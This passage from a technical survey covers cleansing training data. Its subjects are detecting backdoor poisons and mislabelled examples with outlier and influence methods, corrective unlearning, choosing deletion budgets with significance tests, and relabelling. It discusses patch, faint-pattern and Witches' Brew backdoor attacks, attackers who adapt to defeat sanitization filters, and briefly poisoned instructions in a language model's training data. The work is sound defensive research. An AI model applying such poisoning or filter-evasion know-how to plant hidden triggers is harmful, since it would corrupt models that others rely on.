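The main experiment used 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set, and the results are averages over three runs. One attack spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and another added a small patch. Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack, targeted a single test image. The next table gives the percentage of poisoned images each method found, followed by the approximate percentage of the whole training set it flagged, calculated from the published precision.

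| Method | Faint pattern, found / flagged | Witches' Brew, found / flagged | Patch, found / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88 / 68 | 97 / 69 | 88 / 25 |
| Activation clustering | 99 / 45 | 93 / 44 | 95 / 43 |
| TRAK | 71 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 94 / 49 |
| EK-FAC | 100 / 34 | 17 / 22 | 67 / 24 |
| Δ-Influence | 100 / 8 | 19 / 6 | 99 / 6 |

Removing a given percentage of images at random would find about the same percentage of the poisons, so TRAK did no better than chance on Witches' Brew and EK-FAC did slightly worse. Activation clustering found nearly all the poisons but flagged almost half the dataset, probably because it discarded the smaller cluster in many clean classes. Spectral signatures flagged two thirds of the images in two of the attacks, far more than in Tran and colleagues' experiments, so its poor results are partly due to the chosen cut-off.

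Retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence kept the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Activation clustering and EK-FAC each did so in three. The comparison did not include GAS, another influence defence, so it doesn't show whether GAS or Δ-Influence is better.

Against the Witches' Brew attack, Δ-Influence flagged only 97 of the 500 poisons, along with over 2,800 clean images. Yet deleting everything it flagged stopped the attack, while deleting only the other 403 poisons left the attack's success rate at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisons make the attack succeed. That may be right, but removing the clean images may also have helped stop it. Deleting only those images would have tested this. The attack also has only one target image per run, so the success rates are based on very few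 predictions.

The method is more precise when it uses more affected test images. In Li and colleagues' test of a patch trigger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the share of flagged images that were poisons rose from 49% with one affected test image to 67% with five. Using a known poison from the training set as the query is less reliable, and on CIFAR-10 with Witches' Brew it left the attack's success at 100%. The same kind of search extends to text, where *f-INE* ranks the poisoned instructions in a language model's training data by their influence on the model's slanted answers.

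### Defences from 2025 and 2026

The two outlier methods from 2018 are no longer the strongest, but researchers still use them as reference points. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the original versions because they are widely used. It notes that SPECTRE, a variant with a more robust estimate of how the features vary, outperforms spectral signatures under several attacks. *RPP* (2026) reports that existing defences detect far fewer poisons and raise more false alarms when some classes have many more images than others.

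*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms caused by ordinary variation within a class. The spectral signatures method compares every image with the same class average, so an unusual but clean image can look suspicious. SCR instead gives each image its own baseline, the weighted average of trusted images' features that comes closest to the image's own features. It subtracts this baseline and checks whether the remainders for many images in the class point in the same direction. An unusual clean image may leave a large remainder, but it is unlikely to share that remainder with hundreds of others.

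In tests with up to twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, SCR found over 99.5% of the poisons on average and flagged under 2% of the clean images. After removal and retraining, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average, and accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what perfect removal gives. But in a dataset of 50,000 images with 1% poisoning, flagging 2% of the clean images would flag 990 of them, about twice the number of poisons. SCR also needs trusted images, 30 per class in these tests, and assumes the attacker has a single target class.

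Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, use the low loss of poisoned examples to identify them. Their method, HARVEY, trains a reference model on the poisons, which are easier to learn, whereas earlier defences trained one to recognise clean examples. They report near-perfect removal of backdoors with a negligible drop in accuracy.

High detection rates against published attacks overstate how well a filter protects, because an attacker who knows about the filter can plan for it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that such attackers can weaken a broad range of anomaly filters, though these filters stop many attacks designed without a filter in mind. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS against an attacker who knew about it and found that GAS identified the poisons only slightly less well, but that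 result covers only the strategies they tried.

### When some of the poisons remain

Removing only some of the poisons may help very little. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, planted 500 images with a small white trigger in CIFAR-10, then retrained without a random share of them, representing the poisons a user had found. Accuracy on triggered images did not improve when they removed less than 80% of the poisons. About 100 remaining poisons, 0.2% of the training set, could therefore be enough to keep the backdoor working.

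Removing only some of the bad examples does help with ordinary label errors. When Goel and colleagues swapped half the labels between cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as they removed more of the wrong labels. Each mislabelled cat moves the boundary between the classes a little, so removing some of them moves it part of the way back. A backdoor is one simple association, so it persists as long as enough poisoned examples remain for the network to learn it.

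The number of poisons that must be removed also depends on the attack and on which poisons the detector finds. Tran and colleagues stopped a backdoor by removing 77% of its poisons, but that attack had been relatively weak. Li and colleagues found that the patch trigger's success rate fell as they removed more poisons, while the faint pattern kept working until nearly all were gone. A detector that finds the most influential poisons may also achieve more than the random sample in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

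Goel and colleagues define corrective unlearning as undoing the damage from bad training examples when only some of them are known. Researchers normally judge unlearning methods against retraining, but here a retrained model learns the backdoor again from the poisons that remain. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) instead changes the trained network, shrinking the parameters that matter much more for the known poisons than for the rest of the data. Since the undiscovered poisons use the same trigger, they depend on many of the same parameters.

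SSD removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisons identified, but accuracy on clean images fell by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It did not undo the effect of swapping cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues found a few parameters that were extremely important for the backdoor but none as important for the swapped labels, whose effect seems to be spread across the network. *Potion* (2024) reduced the average accuracy loss from SSD's 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025) found, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that the results of unlearning without retraining vary considerably with the type of attack, even when the user knows every poison.

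## Deciding how many examples to remove and checking that it helped

A ranking of suspicious examples does not determine how many to delete. Many of the experiments above chose this number using test accuracy, but a user who does the same no longer has an untouched test set for measuring the result, so the number has to be chosen using other held-out data. The final check also has to be sensitive enough to detect small gains, since they are often a fraction of a percentage point.

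### A procedure

It helps to divide the validation set into a scoring split, for ranking the training examples, and a budget split, for choosing how many to delete.

1. Train on the full training set and compute each example's validation influence on the scoring split. Self-influence and most outlier scores don't need this split, so with those methods the whole validation set can serve as the budget split.
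2. Write down a short list of budgets in advance, such as 0, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. Zero belongs on the list because removal may not help.
3. For each budget, delete the top-ranked examples, retrain from scratch with several random seeds, and average the results on the budget split. Choose the best budget, or a smaller one if the difference is within the noise.
4. With new seeds, train three sets of models: one without the selected examples, one without an equal number of random examples (a new draw for each seed), and one on all the data.
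5. Evaluate these models on the test set once.

Step 3 takes 25 training runs with five budgets and five seeds, and step 4 takes 60 with 20 seeds. At ten minutes a run, the whole check takes about 14 hours, compared with 347 days for leave-one-out retraining on 50,000 images.

Deleting images also reduces the number of SGD steps per epoch. Shrinking the batches in proportion, for example from 256 to 192 images after deleting a quarter of the data, keeps the number of steps the same. The random control needs the same adjustment.

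Cleanlab's *Improving ML Performance via Data Curation with Train vs Test Splits*, a guide to software for finding data errors, advises keeping test data out of every step that cleans the training data. It also warns against comparing models on different versions of the test data. A user who corrects test labels should therefore re-evaluate all the models on the corrected set.

### Choosing the budget

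Hara and colleagues told reviewers that one can choose how many examples to remove by trying different numbers and keeping the one with the lowest error on an additional held-out set. They promised to add this rule to the paper, and the published version refers readers to an appendix for a way to choose the number. The held-out set can be small because it is used to choose only one number. They reported that 500 images were enough on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

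Five hundred digits seem too few for choosing how many examples to remove from MNIST. At an error rate of 0.9%, a network misclassifies four or five of them, and an improvement of a tenth of a percentage point amounts to half a digit, so many removal counts would tie. The rule may pick a good number on average over many repetitions while single choices vary widely. Comparing the average loss instead of the number of errors would use more information from each image, since the loss also reflects changes in the network's confidence.

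Some detectors set their own cut-off, as AUM does with its fake class and confident learning does with its class thresholds. Both estimate how many labels are wrong, which isn't necessarily the best number to delete. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) found that the F1 score of TracIn's self-influence fell substantially when it flagged too many or too few images, and that the number confident learning flagged was close to the best one.

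They then used two collections with an unknown number of errors. The training labels of CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection, come from software that reads radiologists' reports. METER-ML contains 86,599 images of six kinds of methane-emitting facility, with training labels from public records that can be out of date. Experts labelled the validation and test images in both. The detector applied confident learning to a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. This model trains so quickly that the researchers could try many removal amounts for each class and keep the one that worked best on the validation set.

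An image in these datasets can have several labels, so a user can delete either the whole image or only the suspect label. Deleting whole images worked poorly. Deleting single labels worked about as well as tuning how much to delete for each class, except on small samples of METER-ML, where tuning did better.

Srikanth and colleagues found that removal helped most with training sets of about 4,000 to 20,000 images, and that the gains shrank as the sets grew. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. With 5% of CheXpert, removal raised AUC by 3.27 points for an enlarged heart and 3.04 for collapsed lung tissue, but lowered it by 0.46 for fluid in the lungs. With 5% of METER-ML, it raised AUC by 6.05 points for landfills. For lung consolidation, removal seemed to do harm with a quarter or more of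 CheXpert. They suggest that models trained on more data tolerate errors better, and that the detector also removes correctly labeled images. They compared removal with removing nothing, rather than with removing images at random, and the largest of the many per-class gains are probably partly luck.

### How small a gain the test can detect

If a model misclassifies a share $p$ of $n$ test images, the standard error of its measured error rate is

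$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.09 percentage points at an error rate of 0.9% and 0.37 points at 16.5%, which are typical error rates for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Hara and colleagues. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error would be 0.13 and 0.52 points, so a gain of 0.1 points would be undetectable.

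Testing both models on the same images is much more sensitive, because the models are both right or both wrong on most images, and those images don't affect the difference in accuracy. Of the $n$ test images, let $b$ be the number that only the original model misclassifies and $c$ the number that only the cleansed model misclassifies. The gain in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

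Suppose removing harmful examples reduces the number of misclassified digits from 90 to 80. If it corrects 12 errors and introduces 2 new ones, the gain of 0.10 percentage points has a standard error of 0.037, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If it corrects 40 and introduces 30, the gain is the same but the standard error is 0.084, and chance could easily explain the result.

Models trained with different seeds have different errors, so the comparison should be repeated over several seeds. For each seed $r$, let $d_r$ be the error after random removal minus the error after selected removal. The average of $d_r$ over $R$ seeds estimates the gain from selecting images instead of removing them at random. Its standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{R}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The significance test should use these per-seed differences.

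Both runs in a pair should have the same starting parameters and, as far as possible, the same order of batches. If each kind of run has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation within pairs is $\rho$, then

$$s_d=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

An 80% chance of detecting a gain $g$ at the usual 0.05 level takes roughly $7.85\,s_d^2/g^2$ pairs of runs, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. Suzuki and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.084 points between runs on MNIST. At that level, detecting a gain of 0.05 points takes about 44 pairs if the two runs in each pair are uncorrelated and 22 if their correlation is 0.5. The correlation may be low, because small early differences can grow during training.

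Extra seeds reduce the noise from training but not the noise from having a limited number of test images. One way to estimate the test-image noise is to compute, for each of the $n$ test images, how much removal changes the share of runs that misclassify it. The standard deviation of these changes, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is the standard error due to the choice of test images. Resampling the seeds and test images together many times gives an estimate that includes both kinds of noise.

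### Deleting groups

An influence score estimates the effect of removing one example, but cleansing removes many. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions* (2019) added up the scores for many kinds of groups of examples in real datasets and compared the totals with the actual effects of removing each group. The rank correlation was between 0.8 and 1.0, but the totals tended to underestimate the actual effects.

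A linear model fitted by least squares shows why. The exact change in parameters from deleting a group $G$ is

$$\theta_{-G}-\hat\theta=\frac1N\,(H-H_G)^{-1}\sum_{j\in G}\nabla\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$$

where $H_G$ is the group's contribution to the Hessian $H$. The influence estimate uses $H$ in place of $H-H_G$, as if the deleted examples still resisted the movement. The error grows with the group's share of the curvature.

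In the four-point example, (10,10) and (2,4) together supply 104 of the 109 units of curvature. Their influence estimates add up to a change in slope of −0.0017, while the true change from deleting both is −0.0367, about 22 times as large. The estimated changes in validation loss add up to −0.0006, which has the right sign but is only about a tenth of the true change of −0.0061. Adding the two true leave-one-out effects gave the wrong sign. Summed influence estimates can therefore predict the effect of deleting several points better than summed exact results for single deletions, because the estimates all describe small movements from the same fitted model.

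A high correlation across varied groups still doesn't mean that the 100 worst-scoring images are the worst group of 100. The ranking may miss near-duplicates, because removing one has little effect while the other remains. A user can check for this by plotting the predicted and actual changes in validation loss as more images are removed. If the two curves separate early, it is safer to delete in several rounds and recompute the scores after each, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did with poisoned examples. Deleting 1,000 images in ten rounds of 100 takes ten training runs.

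### Scores that change between runs

*f-INE* describes a small MNIST network trained under two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images. One of the images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

Averaging over runs doesn't fully determine which image is worse. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which removing one image always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who trains a single model should remove the first image because its gain is certain, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

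*f-INE* defines influence by how easily one could tell runs that include an example from runs that leave it out. To avoid retraining hundreds of times, the algorithm compares gradients after each epoch of one run. It measures how well the gradient of a query example matches the gradients of a random batch that includes the training example, and of another batch that doesn't. Over many epochs this gives two distributions. Any threshold between them has a false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a false-negative rate $\beta$, and the score is

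$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

at the threshold where this is largest in size. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, $\mu$ would be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The algorithm also trains an auxiliary model and subtracts its signal, which makes the measurements from successive epochs more independent.

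On MNIST with 20% wrong labels, ranking by this score found on average 3.83% more of the errors than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK, but only 0.05% more than TracIn. In a language model experiment, the scores varied 64% less across three training runs than those of LESS, a variant of TracIn. The main benefit is therefore more stable scores, though this stability hardly helped to find wrong labels on MNIST.

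A simpler precaution is to compute the scores with several seeds and compare the resulting removal lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists that each contain 5% of the images have a similarity of about 0.026, so a value near that means the ranking is mostly noise. Deleting only images that appear on most of the lists reduces this noise. Another sign of unstable scores is that removal helps when the model is retrained with the original seed but not with new ones.

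### Overfitting the validation set

Choosing the best of several budgets exaggerates its benefit. If ten budgets are equally good and their measured errors vary independently with a standard error of 0.2 points, the best of them will appear, on average, about 0.3 points better than it really is. Choosing which images to delete involves far more options, so the exaggeration on the scoring split can be much greater.

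A gain that shrinks from the scoring split to the budget split, and again on the test set, is a sign of this overfitting. A larger scoring split and a short list of budgets both help reduce it. They don't help if the validation images come from the wrong population, a problem that MIT's course lecture *Data-centric Evaluation* (2023) lists among the common pitfalls of evaluation. If most of the validation images come from one hospital's scanner, removal by influence score will tend to delete images that make the model less accurate on that scanner's images, and a test set from the same hospital won't reveal the mistake.

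### Losing rare but correct examples

Rare examples are easy to delete by mistake, and the damage can be hard to see in an average. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy fell slightly overall but much more on the test images that depended on the deleted pictures. Average loss can also hide severe failures on rare groups, according to the MIT lecture.

The results for single classes on CheXpert suggest that this concern also applies to automatic cleaning of real datasets. A user should therefore compare errors class by class and count the images removed from each class. Even then, rare groups are hard to check. A group that makes up 1% of a 10,000-image test set has only 100 images, so an error rate of around 16.5% would have a standard error of 3.7 points. A five-point rise in that group's error would raise the overall error by only 0.05 points. The best remedy is to collect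 more test images from rare groups. Limiting the share of each class that may be deleted gives some protection without new data.

### 870,514 app records

Difficult examples can matter in the same way outside image classification. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) tried to clean a dataset of 870,514 phone apps. An app has the label "removed" if it had left the store by a later date and "stable" if it was still there. The aim is to predict which apps break the store's rules, so the label is wrong for an app that its developer withdrew voluntarily and for a spam app that nobody has caught yet.

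The researchers used three detectors. An isolation forest flagged unusual apps within each class. Neighbourhood disagreement flagged an app if most of its nearest neighbours had the other label. Prediction inconsistency flagged an app if a logistic regression trained on other apps predicted the other label. They deleted the flagged apps from the training data, retrained an ensemble of decision-tree models, and tested it on 261,155 apps they had left untouched.

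| Apps deleted from training | Number deleted | Test AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 | |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 | −0.0009 |
| Isolation forest | 30,430 | 0.7882 | −0.0026 |
| Neighbourhood disagreement | 162,690 | 0.7852 | −0.0056 |
| Prediction inconsistency | 185,451 | 0.7681 | −0.0227 |
| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | 0.7690 | −0.0218 |

No deletion improved the model. The study has no significance tests, but a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.0009 for one AUC on a test set of this size. The drop in AUC from deleting the apps that all three detectors flagged could therefore be due to chance, but the drops of 0.02 are too large for that.

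Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give three reasons. The apps that all three detectors flag make up less than 1% of the data, too few to change an overall score much. The larger flagged groups contain difficult apps that help the model find the boundary between the classes. And the test labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so a model that predicts rule-breaking better could still lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label.

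There was no random control, but other results suggest that the smaller training set did not cause the loss. The same kind of ensemble reached an AUC of 0.7937 when its members trained on balanced samples of 100,000 apps, slightly better than with the full training set. The loss also does not depend only on the number of deletions. In a single-model version of the test, deleting about 122,000 apps with a stricter isolation forest lowered AUC by 0.0102, while deleting 162,690 with neighbourhood disagreement lowered it by 0.0048.

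The researchers also trained a model only on apps that all three detectors had flagged. Its test AUC was 0.25, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, which they take as evidence of systematic labelling errors. But the way these apps were selected nearly guarantees this result. Prediction inconsistency selects apps whose labels are the opposite of what their features suggest, so a model trained on them will learn the reverse of the usual pattern even if every label is right. A comparison with malware scans is better evidence of labelling errors. Two scanning tools confirmed some of the removed apps as malicious under the strictest criterion, and the share of flagged apps in this group was only 0.43 times the share among all removed apps. Many of the flagged removed apps outside this group may have been withdrawn voluntarily.

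Swapping the labels of the apps on which all the detectors agreed didn't help either. An earlier version of that experiment had shown a small gain, but it disappeared once the researchers kept the validation set fixed.

### When random deletion helps

Random removal is a control for the size of the training set, but it can itself improve a model. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, prove a condition under which deleting one random example lowers the expected test loss. They consider a model that minimises

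$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w;z_i)+\lambda R(w)$$

where $w$ are the parameters, $R$ is a penalty such as the sum of their squares, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The whole expression must be strongly convex, which is typically not true of neural networks.

At the minimum $\hat w$, the gradients of the training examples no longer add up to zero. They add up to $-\lambda\nabla R(\hat w)$, because the penalty balances them. Deleting a random example therefore moves the parameters on average by about $-\frac{\lambda}{N}H^{-1}\nabla R(\hat w)$, towards a smaller penalty, where $H$ is the Hessian of the whole expression. If $L$ is the test loss, deletion helps on average when

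$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\,\nabla L(\hat w)^\top H^{-1}\nabla R(\hat w)>\frac{C}{2}$$

The left side is the estimated fall in test loss, and $C$ bounds the error from treating the loss as linear.

Raising $\lambda$ by a factor of $1+1/N$ would move the parameters by the same amount. Random deletion is therefore approximately the same as strengthening the penalty, and it helps only if the penalty was too weak for the test data. If the training set is large and comes from the same distribution as the test data, the left side is negative and the condition fails. The condition can hold if the distributions differ, because the model can then fit the training data too closely to do well on the test data.

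The paper works out a special case, linear regression with a squared penalty, noisy training labels and clean test labels. It derives sufficient conditions for deletion to help, but they are very strict. With the paper's example constants, they require the noise variance to be at least 950 times the largest possible squared signal. Deletion might also help with less noise, but the theorem doesn't show that.

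Budhraja and colleagues also ran two image tests, one on MNIST digits and one on CIFAR photographs, in which the training set contained a class that the test set lacked. In the MNIST test, the network trained on the digits 0, 1 and 2 but was tested only on 0 and 1. On both datasets, with either dropout or weight decay as the penalty, leaving out 5% of the training data raised test accuracy for at least one penalty strength. This is weak evidence, because if deletion had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, testing four strengths would produce at least one improvement 94% of the time.

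Their main application is reinforcement learning, in which a system collects new data in rounds as it improves. Deleting a random share of the stored data after each round leaves fewer old examples than new ones. This helped three of the four types of network they tried and made the largest one slightly worse. An ordinary image dataset has no such rounds. If random removal beats no removal on an image dataset, a user should try a stronger penalty before concluding that the dataset contains harmful images.

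### Relabelling, reweighting and inspection

Deleting an example discards its image as well as its label, so even perfect removal recovered less than half of the lost accuracy in Tan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test.

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, use influence scores to decide which labels to change. Suppose a two-class model gives probability $\phi$ to an example's current label, and the gradient of its loss $-\log\phi$ is $g$. Deleting the example takes away $g$. Switching the label also adds the gradient of $-\log(1-\phi)$, which equals $-\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}g$. The total change in the gradient is

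$$-g-\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}\,g=-\frac{g}{1-\phi}$$

so relabelling has $1/(1-\phi)$ times the estimated effect of deletion. If deletion would lower the test loss, relabelling should lower it more.

For $K$ classes, the method removes the current label $m$ and gives every other class $k$ the weight

$$y'_k=\frac{\log(1-\phi_m)}{(K-1)\log\phi_k}$$

These weights needn't add up to 1. They make the example's loss $-\log(1-\phi_m)$, which penalises the network for predicting the old label but doesn't replace that label with any single new one. Kong and colleagues report that their method outperformed methods that discard harmful examples or reduce their weight on ten datasets.

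The proof assumes that the effects of separate examples add up and that the influence estimates are accurate. The predicted advantage of relabelling over deletion is also largest where it is least trustworthy. If the model gives the current label a probability of 10%, relabelling has 1.1 times the effect of deletion, and the label may well be wrong. At 99%, relabelling has 100 times the effect, but the picture might be a valid one with a poor influence score, and the new label would then be false. Kong and colleagues accept this because they aim to lower the test loss, not to recover the true labels. A user who will publish the dataset or train other models on it should change a label only when there is independent evidence for the new one.

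Relabelling is better when the correct label is clear, especially if the dataset is small or many labels are wrong. Deletion is better when no label fits, as with the unidentifiable digits that Hara and colleagues found, or with pictures too damaged to recognise.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, and deletion is the same as setting that weight to zero. If an example's estimated validation influence is $\Delta_j$, reducing its weight from 1 to $w_j$ should change the validation loss by about $(1-w_j)\Delta_j$. An accurate negative score would justify a weight of zero. Intermediate weights make sense when the scores are uncertain, because they let a rare but correct picture keep some of its effect. Hara and colleagues mention a method that sets the weights by minimising the validation loss directly. With one adjustable weight per training example, this method can easily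 overfit a small validation set, so it needs the same separate budget split and random control as deletion.

Human inspection is practical when the list is short. At ten seconds an image, one person can check 1,000 images in under three hours. People can often tell whether a label is wrong, but they cannot see whether an image raises the validation loss, which may be why a reviewer of the paper by Hara and colleagues could not tell which of its photographs to remove. Inspection therefore suits lists of suspected labelling errors better than lists of harmful examples. It is most valuable for rare classes, where a few wrong deletions do the most damage. Mixing in some randomly chosen images, without identifying them to the inspectors, shows how often inspectors would reject an ordinary image.
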